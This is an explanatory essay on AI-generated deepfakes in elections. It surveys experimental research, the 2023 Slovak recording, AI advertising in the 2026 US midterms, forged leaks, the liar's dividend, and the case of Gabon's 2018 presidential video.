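Warnings also only partly reduced a deepfake's influence when the person on screen was a witness rather than the accused. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each on 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated woman say she had seen a local politician driving the car. Viewers who had first read that the video was probably fake thought him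 less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who never saw the video.

The warning made less difference when the witness had been discredited, presumably because viewers had already discounted much of what she said. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. Among people who heard about the fraud and read the warning, the fake still had about half the effect it had on those who heard she was a doctor and read no warning.

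A fact-check can do more than a label because it explains what is false. Dan found that a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage to her invented politician and sometimes eliminated it. Hameleers and colleagues found that fact-checks made people less likely to believe the clips of Pelosi and Buma but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Showing some participants advice on spotting false news before the video had almost no effect.

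The nature of the accusation may explain why only one of the corrections worked. A fact-check that clears a stranger of corruption removes the only reason to dislike him. Most viewers of the Pelosi clip already suspected it was fake, so they learned little from the fact-check.

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the warning or correction to the people who had seen the fake. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to find those people quickly.

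## AI fakes in real elections

Outside the laboratory, the case most often cited as proof that a deepfake can decide who governs is Slovakia's election of 2023.

### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio recording began to spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately called the recording a fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made it harder to publicise the denials. Progressive Slovakia came second to Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators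 called this the first election swung by a deepfake.

In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), de Nadal and Jančárik reply that Slovaks' existing distrust of institutions and the strength of pro-Russian politics explain more of the election result than the recording does. Polling supports them. In a 2023 survey by GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, only 40 percent of Slovaks held Russia mainly responsible for the war in Ukraine. Smer had also led most polls for months before the recording came out.

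The size of Smer's lead is another reason for doubt. It won 22.9 percent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0. To create that whole gap by moving people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the recording would have had to switch about 2.5 percent of all voters, or 74,000 people. That would be one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's supporters, who had more reason than anyone to believe Šimečka's denial. By comparison, British MPs lost only about 1.5 points over expenses claims they really had made.

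Progressive Slovakia's defeat looked like a sudden collapse because two exit polls had put the party narrowly ahead. The recording can't explain why those polls were wrong. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, and by then the recording had been circulating for two days, so any votes it changed should already have shown up in the polls.

Even if Progressive Slovakia had come first, Šimečka might not have become prime minister. He could have formed a coalition with 82 of the 150 seats by joining with two smaller parties and Hlas, a party that had split from Smer, but Hlas chose Fico. Hlas might have chosen differently if Smer had come second, but for the recording to have decided who governed, it would have had to change both the order of the parties and Hlas's decision. The recording may well have reduced Progressive Slovakia's vote, though nobody has measured by how much.

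### What reviewers found in 2024

More than sixty countries held national elections in 2024, and several groups looked for AI fakes in them. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral posts containing AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. According to VICE, they concluded that there was almost no evidence that AI had affected the results.

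In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases compiled by the magazine *WIRED*. They found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In one openly artificial example, Indonesia's Golkar party used AI to show the dead dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates (NPR, 2024).

These reviews found that prominent fakes were rare, but they did not measure whether the fakes changed votes, and they covered an earlier generation of software. Loreben Tuquero of the fact-checking site PolitiFact told Capital News Service (2026) that AI-made material generally didn't look real enough in 2024, and that most misinformation then was text.

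### Canada in 2025

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, a period that included the vote on 28 April. Such a sample can include fakes that nobody noticed, which a count of viral fakes would miss. On X, they searched for terms such as the party leaders' names, and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

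The researchers ran the images through a detector trained on more than five million real and AI-made pictures. In a test on 1,220 hand-checked images from the same platforms, the detector correctly identified 99.2 percent of the real images and 77.9 percent of the AI-made ones. The study calls any AI-made image a deepfake, including art and obvious satire.

The detector flagged 5.9 percent of the election images. Its error rates make it possible to estimate the true share, *t*:

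0.779*t* + 0.008(1 − *t*) = 0.059,

which gives a *t* of about 6.6 percent. The same figures imply that about one in eight of the flagged images was real.

A second AI model sorted the flagged images by their apparent purpose, such as defamation, propaganda or imitation of news photographs. About half were harmless or unrelated to politics. A third model estimated each account's political leaning from its five most recent posts. The detector flagged 9.2 percent of the images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Much of that gap arose because right-leaning accounts were concentrated on X, where AI images were common across the political spectrum. On X alone, the rates were 9.7 percent for right-leaning accounts and 6.5 percent for left-leaning ones. On Bluesky, left-leaning accounts had a slightly higher rate.

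These images made up 7.9 percent of the image posts on X but received only 0.5 percent of the views, so the average AI image got about a seventeenth as many views as the average genuine one. Politically harmful fakes got 0.1 percent of all views. Realistic fabricated pictures were rarer than most other kinds but drew more views than openly defamatory or hateful ones, which is a reason not to judge the danger by the average.

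Livernoche and colleagues studied only still images on three platforms, so their data would not include a fake recording shared in private messages or a video on TikTok.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Canadians mostly posted AI images for free, but campaigns in the US midterms of November 2026 paid to show voters AI-made advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, looked for these advertisements in news reports, searched for AI disclaimers, and had its staff watch for signs of AI. It took its spending estimates from AdImpact, a media-tracking firm.

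| Date of count | Advertisements | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September figures come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a total more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, when the project had found less than $50,000.

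All these totals are too low, since the project can't identify every use of AI. The fall in labelling may partly reflect how the project found advertisements. In May its staff had barely begun their own review of advertisements, and searches for disclaimers tend to find labelled ones. In September, unlabelled advertisements made up 69 percent of the total but 78 percent of the spending. Thirty states require some kind of disclaimer on AI content in political advertising, but federal law does not.

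AI still accounted for a small share of campaign ad spending. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) cites an AdImpact estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, which would put the AI share below 2 percent. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) gives a lower total of $7 billion in late October, which would put the share below 3 percent.

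Not all of that money paid for deception. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes advertisements that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator. In Ohio, a Republican group showed a lifelike Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate, as a party guest who wouldn't go home, stabbing at a leftover cake (Shuham, 2026, *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*). Viewers could get the point without believing that Brown had been at the party. An advertisement about Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, was closer to a forgery. It showed her telling New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, not to say "affordable" (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). She had not said this, and the advertisement carried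 no label.

Republicans told Axios that AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary ones (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). The same is true for Democrats, yet they paid for only 12 percent of the October total. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, thinks Republican voters tolerate AI better because their leaders promote it (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Donald Trump's administration also regularly posts AI imagery, which an analyst quoted by PolitiFact called "a really normalizing force".

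### The fakes of James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democrat who ran for Senate in Texas, was one of the year's most frequent targets of AI fakes. The Republican party's Senate campaign committee made a realistic fake video of him reading aloud social media posts he had written years earlier. The video added invented praise for the posts, with Talarico murmuring "So true. So true." as he read. The committee said that Democrats were panicking at "James Talarico's own words" (The Express Tribune, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026).

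The video carried the words "AI-generated" in small type in a corner. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, told KEYT he missed the label when he first watched. He also thought that seeing a candidate read old posts "lands differently" from reading them, so the video could deceive people even about words that were real.

In September, Ken Paxton's campaign released a video of Talarico apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God was "nonbinary" and created six genders. Dale Leal notes that the video drew on remarks Talarico had made, put them in an absurd setting, and displayed an AI notice after 20 seconds. A third group, Citizens for Sanity, depicted him singing to a tune from *The Sound of Music* about changing children's gender.

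According to The Bulwark, Talarico's campaign had to choose between condemning this last video, which would bring it to the attention of people who had never seen it, and ignoring it, which could let it spread unanswered. Talarico did answer Paxton's video, saying he had tried to ban deepfakes by law "because they are misleading".

The fakes mixed real statements with invented ones, so their effect would be hard to attribute to AI even if somebody had measured it. The real statements came from old posts, which a narrator could have read over an unflattering photograph without AI, as attack advertisements did for decades.

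### Did the advertisements sway voters?

NPR stated its conclusion in a headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Talarico's 12.1-point victory is the obvious example, but it rules out only an effect large enough to defeat him. If the fakes reduced his margin by three points, he would have won by about 15 without them. He also ran well ahead of other Texas Democrats, so the fakes evidently did not eliminate his personal advantage over Paxton, though they may have reduced it.

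Republican losses elsewhere don't settle the question either, because campaigns didn't choose at random where to use AI. Those that were already behind may have been more willing to take risks. Voters also saw a great deal of other advertising. By early September, Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on advertising since the May runoff, and groups supporting Paxton had spent less than $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). Outside groups then spent heavily. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports more than $112 million of advertising in the race between 8 and 27 September, and Paxton's own campaign paid for almost none of it. His Genesis video therefore probably reached people mainly through social media and news reports.

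A fair test would randomly assign media markets to get the AI advertisement, the same attack made with ordinary footage, or neither. Comparing the first two groups would show what AI adds, and comparing either with the third would show what the attack itself does. Campaigns can run this kind of test. In 2006 the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let political scientists randomise where and when his television advertisements ran. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, found that the advertisements raised his support considerably but the gain soon disappeared.

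Small effects need very large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference in support between two groups of survey respondents in a close race, researchers need about

2 × 0.25 × (2.8 / 0.01)² ≈ 39,000

people in each group. (The 2.8 reflects the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 80 percent chance of detection.) Ordinary election polls interview about a thousand people, so they could easily miss a one-point effect. The 2026 results support a weaker claim than NPR's headline, which is that AI advertising didn't rescue Republicans in a bad year for their party.

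### Forged leaks

AI fakes can be documents as well as videos. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to Russian operators who had used the chatbot to fake leaked documents. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, a report by the news site The Record, the operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them publicly.

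This resembles the Zinoviev letter, except that software did the writing. A forged memo can be harder to expose than a forged video because it has no face or voice to check for signs of forgery. The local staff may have mattered as much as the software, since a leak needs a believable source and a research centre with real employees could look like one.

An official denial is evidence that a claim reached people officials cared about, but not that many believed it, let alone that anyone voted differently. Officials sometimes deny a rumour because they expect the denial to work, and the denial may spread the rumour further. OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches on its own service, and forgers can run AI models on their own computers instead.

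The same announcement included an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The articles got more attention than the operation's AI-written social media comments, which seem to have drawn little response. In both operations, getting material published somewhere credible was harder than producing it, as it was for the hackers who offered Trump's campaign files to newspapers in 2024.

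### Do voters punish campaigns that use fakes?

Greenwood cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he or she never said. 84 percent objected even to using AI to imitate a campaign's own candidate.

Disapproval loses a campaign votes only if people care more about what it did than about who wins. *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) describes a test of this in a survey and two experiments on 7,635 Americans. Participants objected strongly to deceptive uses of AI, and reading about them increased support for halting AI development. But their opinion of the party responsible hardly fell. In the defection rule, deception by one's own side has a small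 *c*, and most partisans have a *D* well above it.

Voters must also notice the deception before they can punish it. Most of the 2026 advertisements had no label, and even Farid overlooked one that did. A 2024 experiment by New York University's Center on Technology Policy found that AI labels lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who had made the advertisement. If so, leaving the label off may protect the candidate, which gives sponsors a reason to avoid labels wherever the law lets them.

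Some commercial evidence suggests that AI advertisements put people off for other reasons. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. They were judging quality rather than honesty, and their preference may not last as the software improves.

The Republicans' defeat in 2026 is poor evidence that the advertisements failed or caused a backlash, because Republican candidates lost across Texas, including those few voters could have connected with a deepfake.

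### When a fake could decide an election

Let *r* be the share of voters who come across a fake before voting, and *k* the share of those who switch from the target to the opponent because of it. The margin then moves by 2*rk*. If a fake reaches one voter in five and changes the vote of one in a hundred of them, the effect is

2 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.004,

or 0.4 points. Three of the 435 races for the US House in 2024 were closer than that. The figures for *r* and *k* are guesses, but *k* would have to be many times larger for a fake to overturn a lead like Talarico's.

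Besides a close race, a forger would want a late release, a target voters barely know, and some obstacle to a quick rebuttal. Here is how four prominent cases compare.

| Case | Winning margin | Release | Target | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2023 | 5 points | Two days before | Well-known party leader | Immediate, but during the campaign ban |
| New Hampshire primary, 2024 | About 44 points | Two days before | US president | Officials intervened the next day |
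| Irish presidency, 2025 | About 34 points | In the final week | Leading candidate | Immediate |
| Texas Senate, 2026 | 12.1 points | Paxton's video about eight weeks before | Well-known candidate | Ample time |

Before the New Hampshire primary, a political consultant sent thousands of voters a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Biden won easily, although supporters had to write in his name. In Ireland, a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly was withdrawing from the race, but she won with 63 percent of the vote.

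None of the four cases met every condition. Slovakia came closest because the recording was released late and the law made it harder to rebut, but Šimečka was well known, and a five-point gap is large for one recording to create. The Ohio advertisement about Brown appeared in a very tight race, but it came out in April, and Brown had served three terms in the Senate.

A fake of a candidate for county office, sent to local phones the night before the vote, could meet all four. It would also be the easiest kind to miss, because the Wesleyan project and the 2024 reviewers relied heavily on news reports to find their cases, and few reporters cover county races.

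## How the possibility of fakes protects the guilty

A politician who appears in a genuine recording can now claim that it is an AI fake. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, popularised the term *liar's dividend* in 2019 for the support a politician keeps by calling genuine evidence fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two ways a politician can benefit from claiming that real evidence is fake. The first is to create doubt about evidence in general. In 2017, after photographs showed police violence in Catalonia, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. The second is to rally supporters against the accuser. Jim Fouts, a mayor in Michigan, said his enemies had released "phony" tapes of him insulting women and Black people to hijack a Martin Luther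 King Day ceremony. Experts thought the tapes were real. In the defection rule, creating doubt lowers *p*, a supporter's estimate that the politician is guilty. Rallying can also raise *D*, her preference for him over his opponent, by making the other side look worse.

### A genuine recording loses force

Convincing fakes weaken genuine evidence even when the accused doesn't deny it. The recording of the governor multiplied voters' odds of his guilt by eight, because it had a 0.8 chance of appearing if he was guilty and a 0.1 chance if he was innocent. Suppose AI raises the chance of such a recording appearing when the governor is innocent from 0.1 to 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the same recording only doubles the odds.

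| Voter | Chance of guilt before | After, if fakes are hard to make | After, if fakes are easy to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalist | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Mild supporter | 25% | 73% | 40% |
| Opponent | 60% | 92% | 75% |
| Cynic | 95% | 99% | 97% |

None of these voters has reasoned badly. The mild supporter's estimate drops most, from 73 percent to 40 percent. If *c*, her dislike of bribery, is 10 and her *D* is 5, she would once have abandoned the governor, because 0.73 × 10 = 7.3, which is more than 5. Now she stays, because 0.40 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5.

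The same caution also protects innocent politicians from fakes. A mild supporter who still multiplied the odds of the governor's guilt by eight would be 73 percent sure of it, when the evidence justified only 40 percent.

Voters may also dismiss genuine recordings too readily. The 0.4 should reflect how often convincing fakes of this kind appear about innocent politicians, not how easy they are to make. Livernoche and colleagues found that politically harmful AI images drew hardly any views during the 2025 Canadian election, but a voter who has heard a lot about deepfakes may think they are far more common than they are.

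### False denials of text and video

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments on 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some participants read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched a clip about ten seconds long.

The researchers then invented different responses from the politician. In one, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, he called the story false or a deepfake and said there was now too much misinformation for anyone to be sure what was true. In another, he blamed his opponents. A comparison group saw no response.

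Both false claims reduced opposition to the politician when the reports were written. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false claim. Blaming opponents raised support most among the politician's own party, as the researchers had expected, but the increase among the other party was more than half as large. Coppock found a similar pattern with policy arguments.

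The claims did not reliably increase support against video in three of four tests. The exception was a test in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when blaming opponents gained about two-thirds as much support against video as it did against text.

The support politicians gained by disputing text reports may have little to do with AI, since they have always been able to say that a newspaper got a story wrong. In the third experiment, claiming misinformation won more support than apologising, but not reliably more than a plain denial. How much the claims changed people's beliefs is also unclear. Three of the experiments that compared the claims with silence found no clear effect on belief in the scandal. The last used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44 percent to about 35.

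The second experiment also tested a fact-check that rejected the politician's false claim, and with it his gain disappeared. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* concludes that fact-checking remains a good defence. That may be right, but the gain in this comparison was barely distinguishable from zero even without the fact-check, so the fact-check had little to remove.

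In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found that falsely calling a video a deepfake did work. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly German students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised.

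Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think somebody had manipulated the video, but the researchers estimated that this suspicion explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Much of the rest may have come from the apology, which amounted to admitting the offence. Without a group that saw no response, the experiment can't show whether the deepfake claim raised the ratings or the apology lowered them.

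The two results therefore don't contradict each other, as a comparison of the video experiments shows.

| | Schiff and colleagues | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| People who saw video | About 3,400 American adults | 182 people in a German sample |
| Scandal | Offensive remarks by former politicians | Slurred speech by serving politicians |
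| Alternative to the false claim | Silence | Apology |
| Main measure | Support for the politician | Perceived leadership |
| Effect of the false claim | No reliable gain in three of four tests | Large gain |

Timing may also matter. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent between the two American video experiments, and was probably even lower by 2024. Grohmann and colleagues note that half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to participants, who may have been less willing to disbelieve something they had seen before.

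One experiment could resolve most of this. Researchers would show the same unfamiliar clips, as video and as transcripts, to people who could vote for the politician. They would randomly vary whether the politician stays silent, apologizes, plainly denies the clip or calls it a deepfake. If the deepfake claim did better than silence, that would show that false denials can work against video. If it also did better than a plain denial, that would show that the possibility of AI fakes makes a false denial more effective. Repeating the experiment every year would show whether the advantage grows as fakes improve.

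### Denials that people want to believe

Two cases from Sudan suggest that people more readily believe a false claim that a recording was made with AI when they want to believe it. In the first, in July 2023, a politician named Mubarak Ardol said that his opponents had used AI to produce a leaked recording of him. Investigators found that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and classed 91 percent as distrusting it. Many commenters thought AI could not yet imitate several people talking over one another and sharing private jokes, an argument that gets weaker as the software improves. Others cited Ardol's reputation. People who comment on a politician's post are a poor sample of the public, but the audience for this denial was plainly hostile.

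A false claim about Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was more successful. He leads the paramilitary force that has been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. Early in the war, the army's supporters claimed that he was dead and footage of him alive was fake. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed 378 people who had since seen a video of him, and 47 percent thought it was fake or weren't sure. Mohamed suggests that some Sudanese wanted him punished and others hoped his death would end the war.

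During the 2026 war with Iran, people mistook real videos for AI-generated ones, including one from Israel's prime minister, according to Wikipedia's *Liar's dividend*.

### Gabon's New Year address

In October 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in Saudi Arabia. His government said so little about his health that some people thought he was dead. On 31 December it released a two-minute address he had recorded abroad. African Arguments' *Gabon’s coup may be over, but its many crises are not* (2019) reports that his right arm seemed partly paralysed, his eyes were unfocused and he slurred his words. Critics noticed that he blinked only about 13 times, less than half as often as usual. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him, called the video a deepfake.

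The video was probably genuine. In Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), Hany Farid said something didn't look right and the detection firm Deeptrace thought it was not a deepfake, but both said they couldn't be certain. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*. A stroke would explain most of what looked odd.

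On 7 January 2019 a group of junior officers seized the national broadcaster and announced a coup, which failed within hours. They apparently believed the address showed the real president and thought he was too ill to govern, although MIT Technology Review argues that the mere idea of deepfakes was enough to speed up the crisis. The officers said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). African Arguments quotes their leader, Kelly Ondo Obiang, calling Bongo "a patient devoid of many of his physical and mental faculties".

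They had other grievances too. Many people believed that Bongo had stolen the 2016 election, and in November 2018 the Constitutional Court had amended the constitution so that his absence would not force a new election. General instability doesn't fully explain the coup attempt either. The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone* (2019) reports that forecasting models rated only two countries in sub-Saharan Africa less likely to have a coup that year, and it treats the absence of a functioning president as more important.

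Suspicion of the video still shows how distrust can discredit genuine evidence. The government released the address to show that Bongo could govern, but his critics saw it as proof of a cover-up. The authorities had also censored news sites that questioned his health, according to Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*. This weakened the publishers best placed to vouch for the video.

The critics may have been right to distrust the government even though they were wrong about the video. In 2025, two years after another coup removed Bongo, a court convicted his wife and son of corruption. Prosecutors said the pair exploited his poor health to run the country for their own profit, according to International IDEA's *Gabon* (2025). Both denied the charges. Bongo got no liar's dividend from the doubts about his address, because he needed people to believe it.

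### Does trust in the news fall?

So far, experiments have found little sign that a false denial lowers trust in the news generally. Schiff and colleagues found no effect in any of the four experiments that compared false denials with silence. Trust was lower after a false denial than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that reporters got the story right. Trust also had little room to fall, since at most a third of participants in the comparison groups said they trusted the media.

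Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on trust either. Participants who thought the clip was manipulated trusted the media slightly less, but this may be because people who already distrust the media are quicker to call any clip fake.

General warnings about deepfakes may do more harm than denials, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that such a warning made people trust even a genuine confession less. Their finding concerns trust in one piece of evidence, not in news as a whole.

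Some researchers predict much larger effects than the experiments found. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School says the main harm from AI media will come from people dismissing real footage as fake. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects constant vigilance to tire people until they assume content is fake unless somebody proves otherwise. Both could be right, because the experiments tested single claims and voters may hear hundreds over several years. But American trust in institutions was already falling, so a further decline alone would not show that deepfakes caused it.

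### How to authenticate a recording

A recording seldom has to stand alone. Suppose investigators also find a payment into the governor's bank account that is four times as likely if he took the bribe as if he didn't. If the payment is independent of the recording, the combined likelihood ratio is

2 × 4 = 8,

and the loyalist is back at 30 percent. Evidence that the recording itself is authentic would also help, by lowering the chance that it would exist if he were innocent.

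Guy Reffitt was charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the riot of January 2021, and his lawyer argued that evidence against him might be AI-generated, according to *Liar's dividend*. But Reffitt's son and a fellow militia member testified against him, and the jury convicted him.

Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers how the International Criminal Court should handle such claims. Investigators can trace a video to the person who filmed it, match the background to satellite images, check the weather and question witnesses. Technical tools are less decisive. A digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a file since investigators collected it, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. Detection software can mistake a compressed but authentic video for a fake.

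All this checking is expensive, while calling a video fake takes almost no effort. Dashti therefore proposes that whoever presents a recording should first show where it came from. Anyone who wants it examined more closely would then have to give a specific reason to doubt it, but wouldn't have to prove that it is fake. Journalists could also ask politicians for a specific reason when they call a recording fake. A governor who says only that AI can fake anything has given no reason to doubt that recording more than any other.

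Courts can spend months deciding whether a recording is genuine, but voters may have only days. A news organisation can save time by publishing its supporting documents with the recording, before the politician can call it fake.

Authentication also persuades only people who trust whoever does it. Mohamed reports that people in Sudan often accuse fact-checkers of bias. The most persuasive witnesses may therefore be those with a reason to protect the politician. A loyalist who distrusts every newspaper in the state might still believe the governor's chief of staff. Donald Trump made the Access Hollywood tape much harder to dismiss when he apologised for it.
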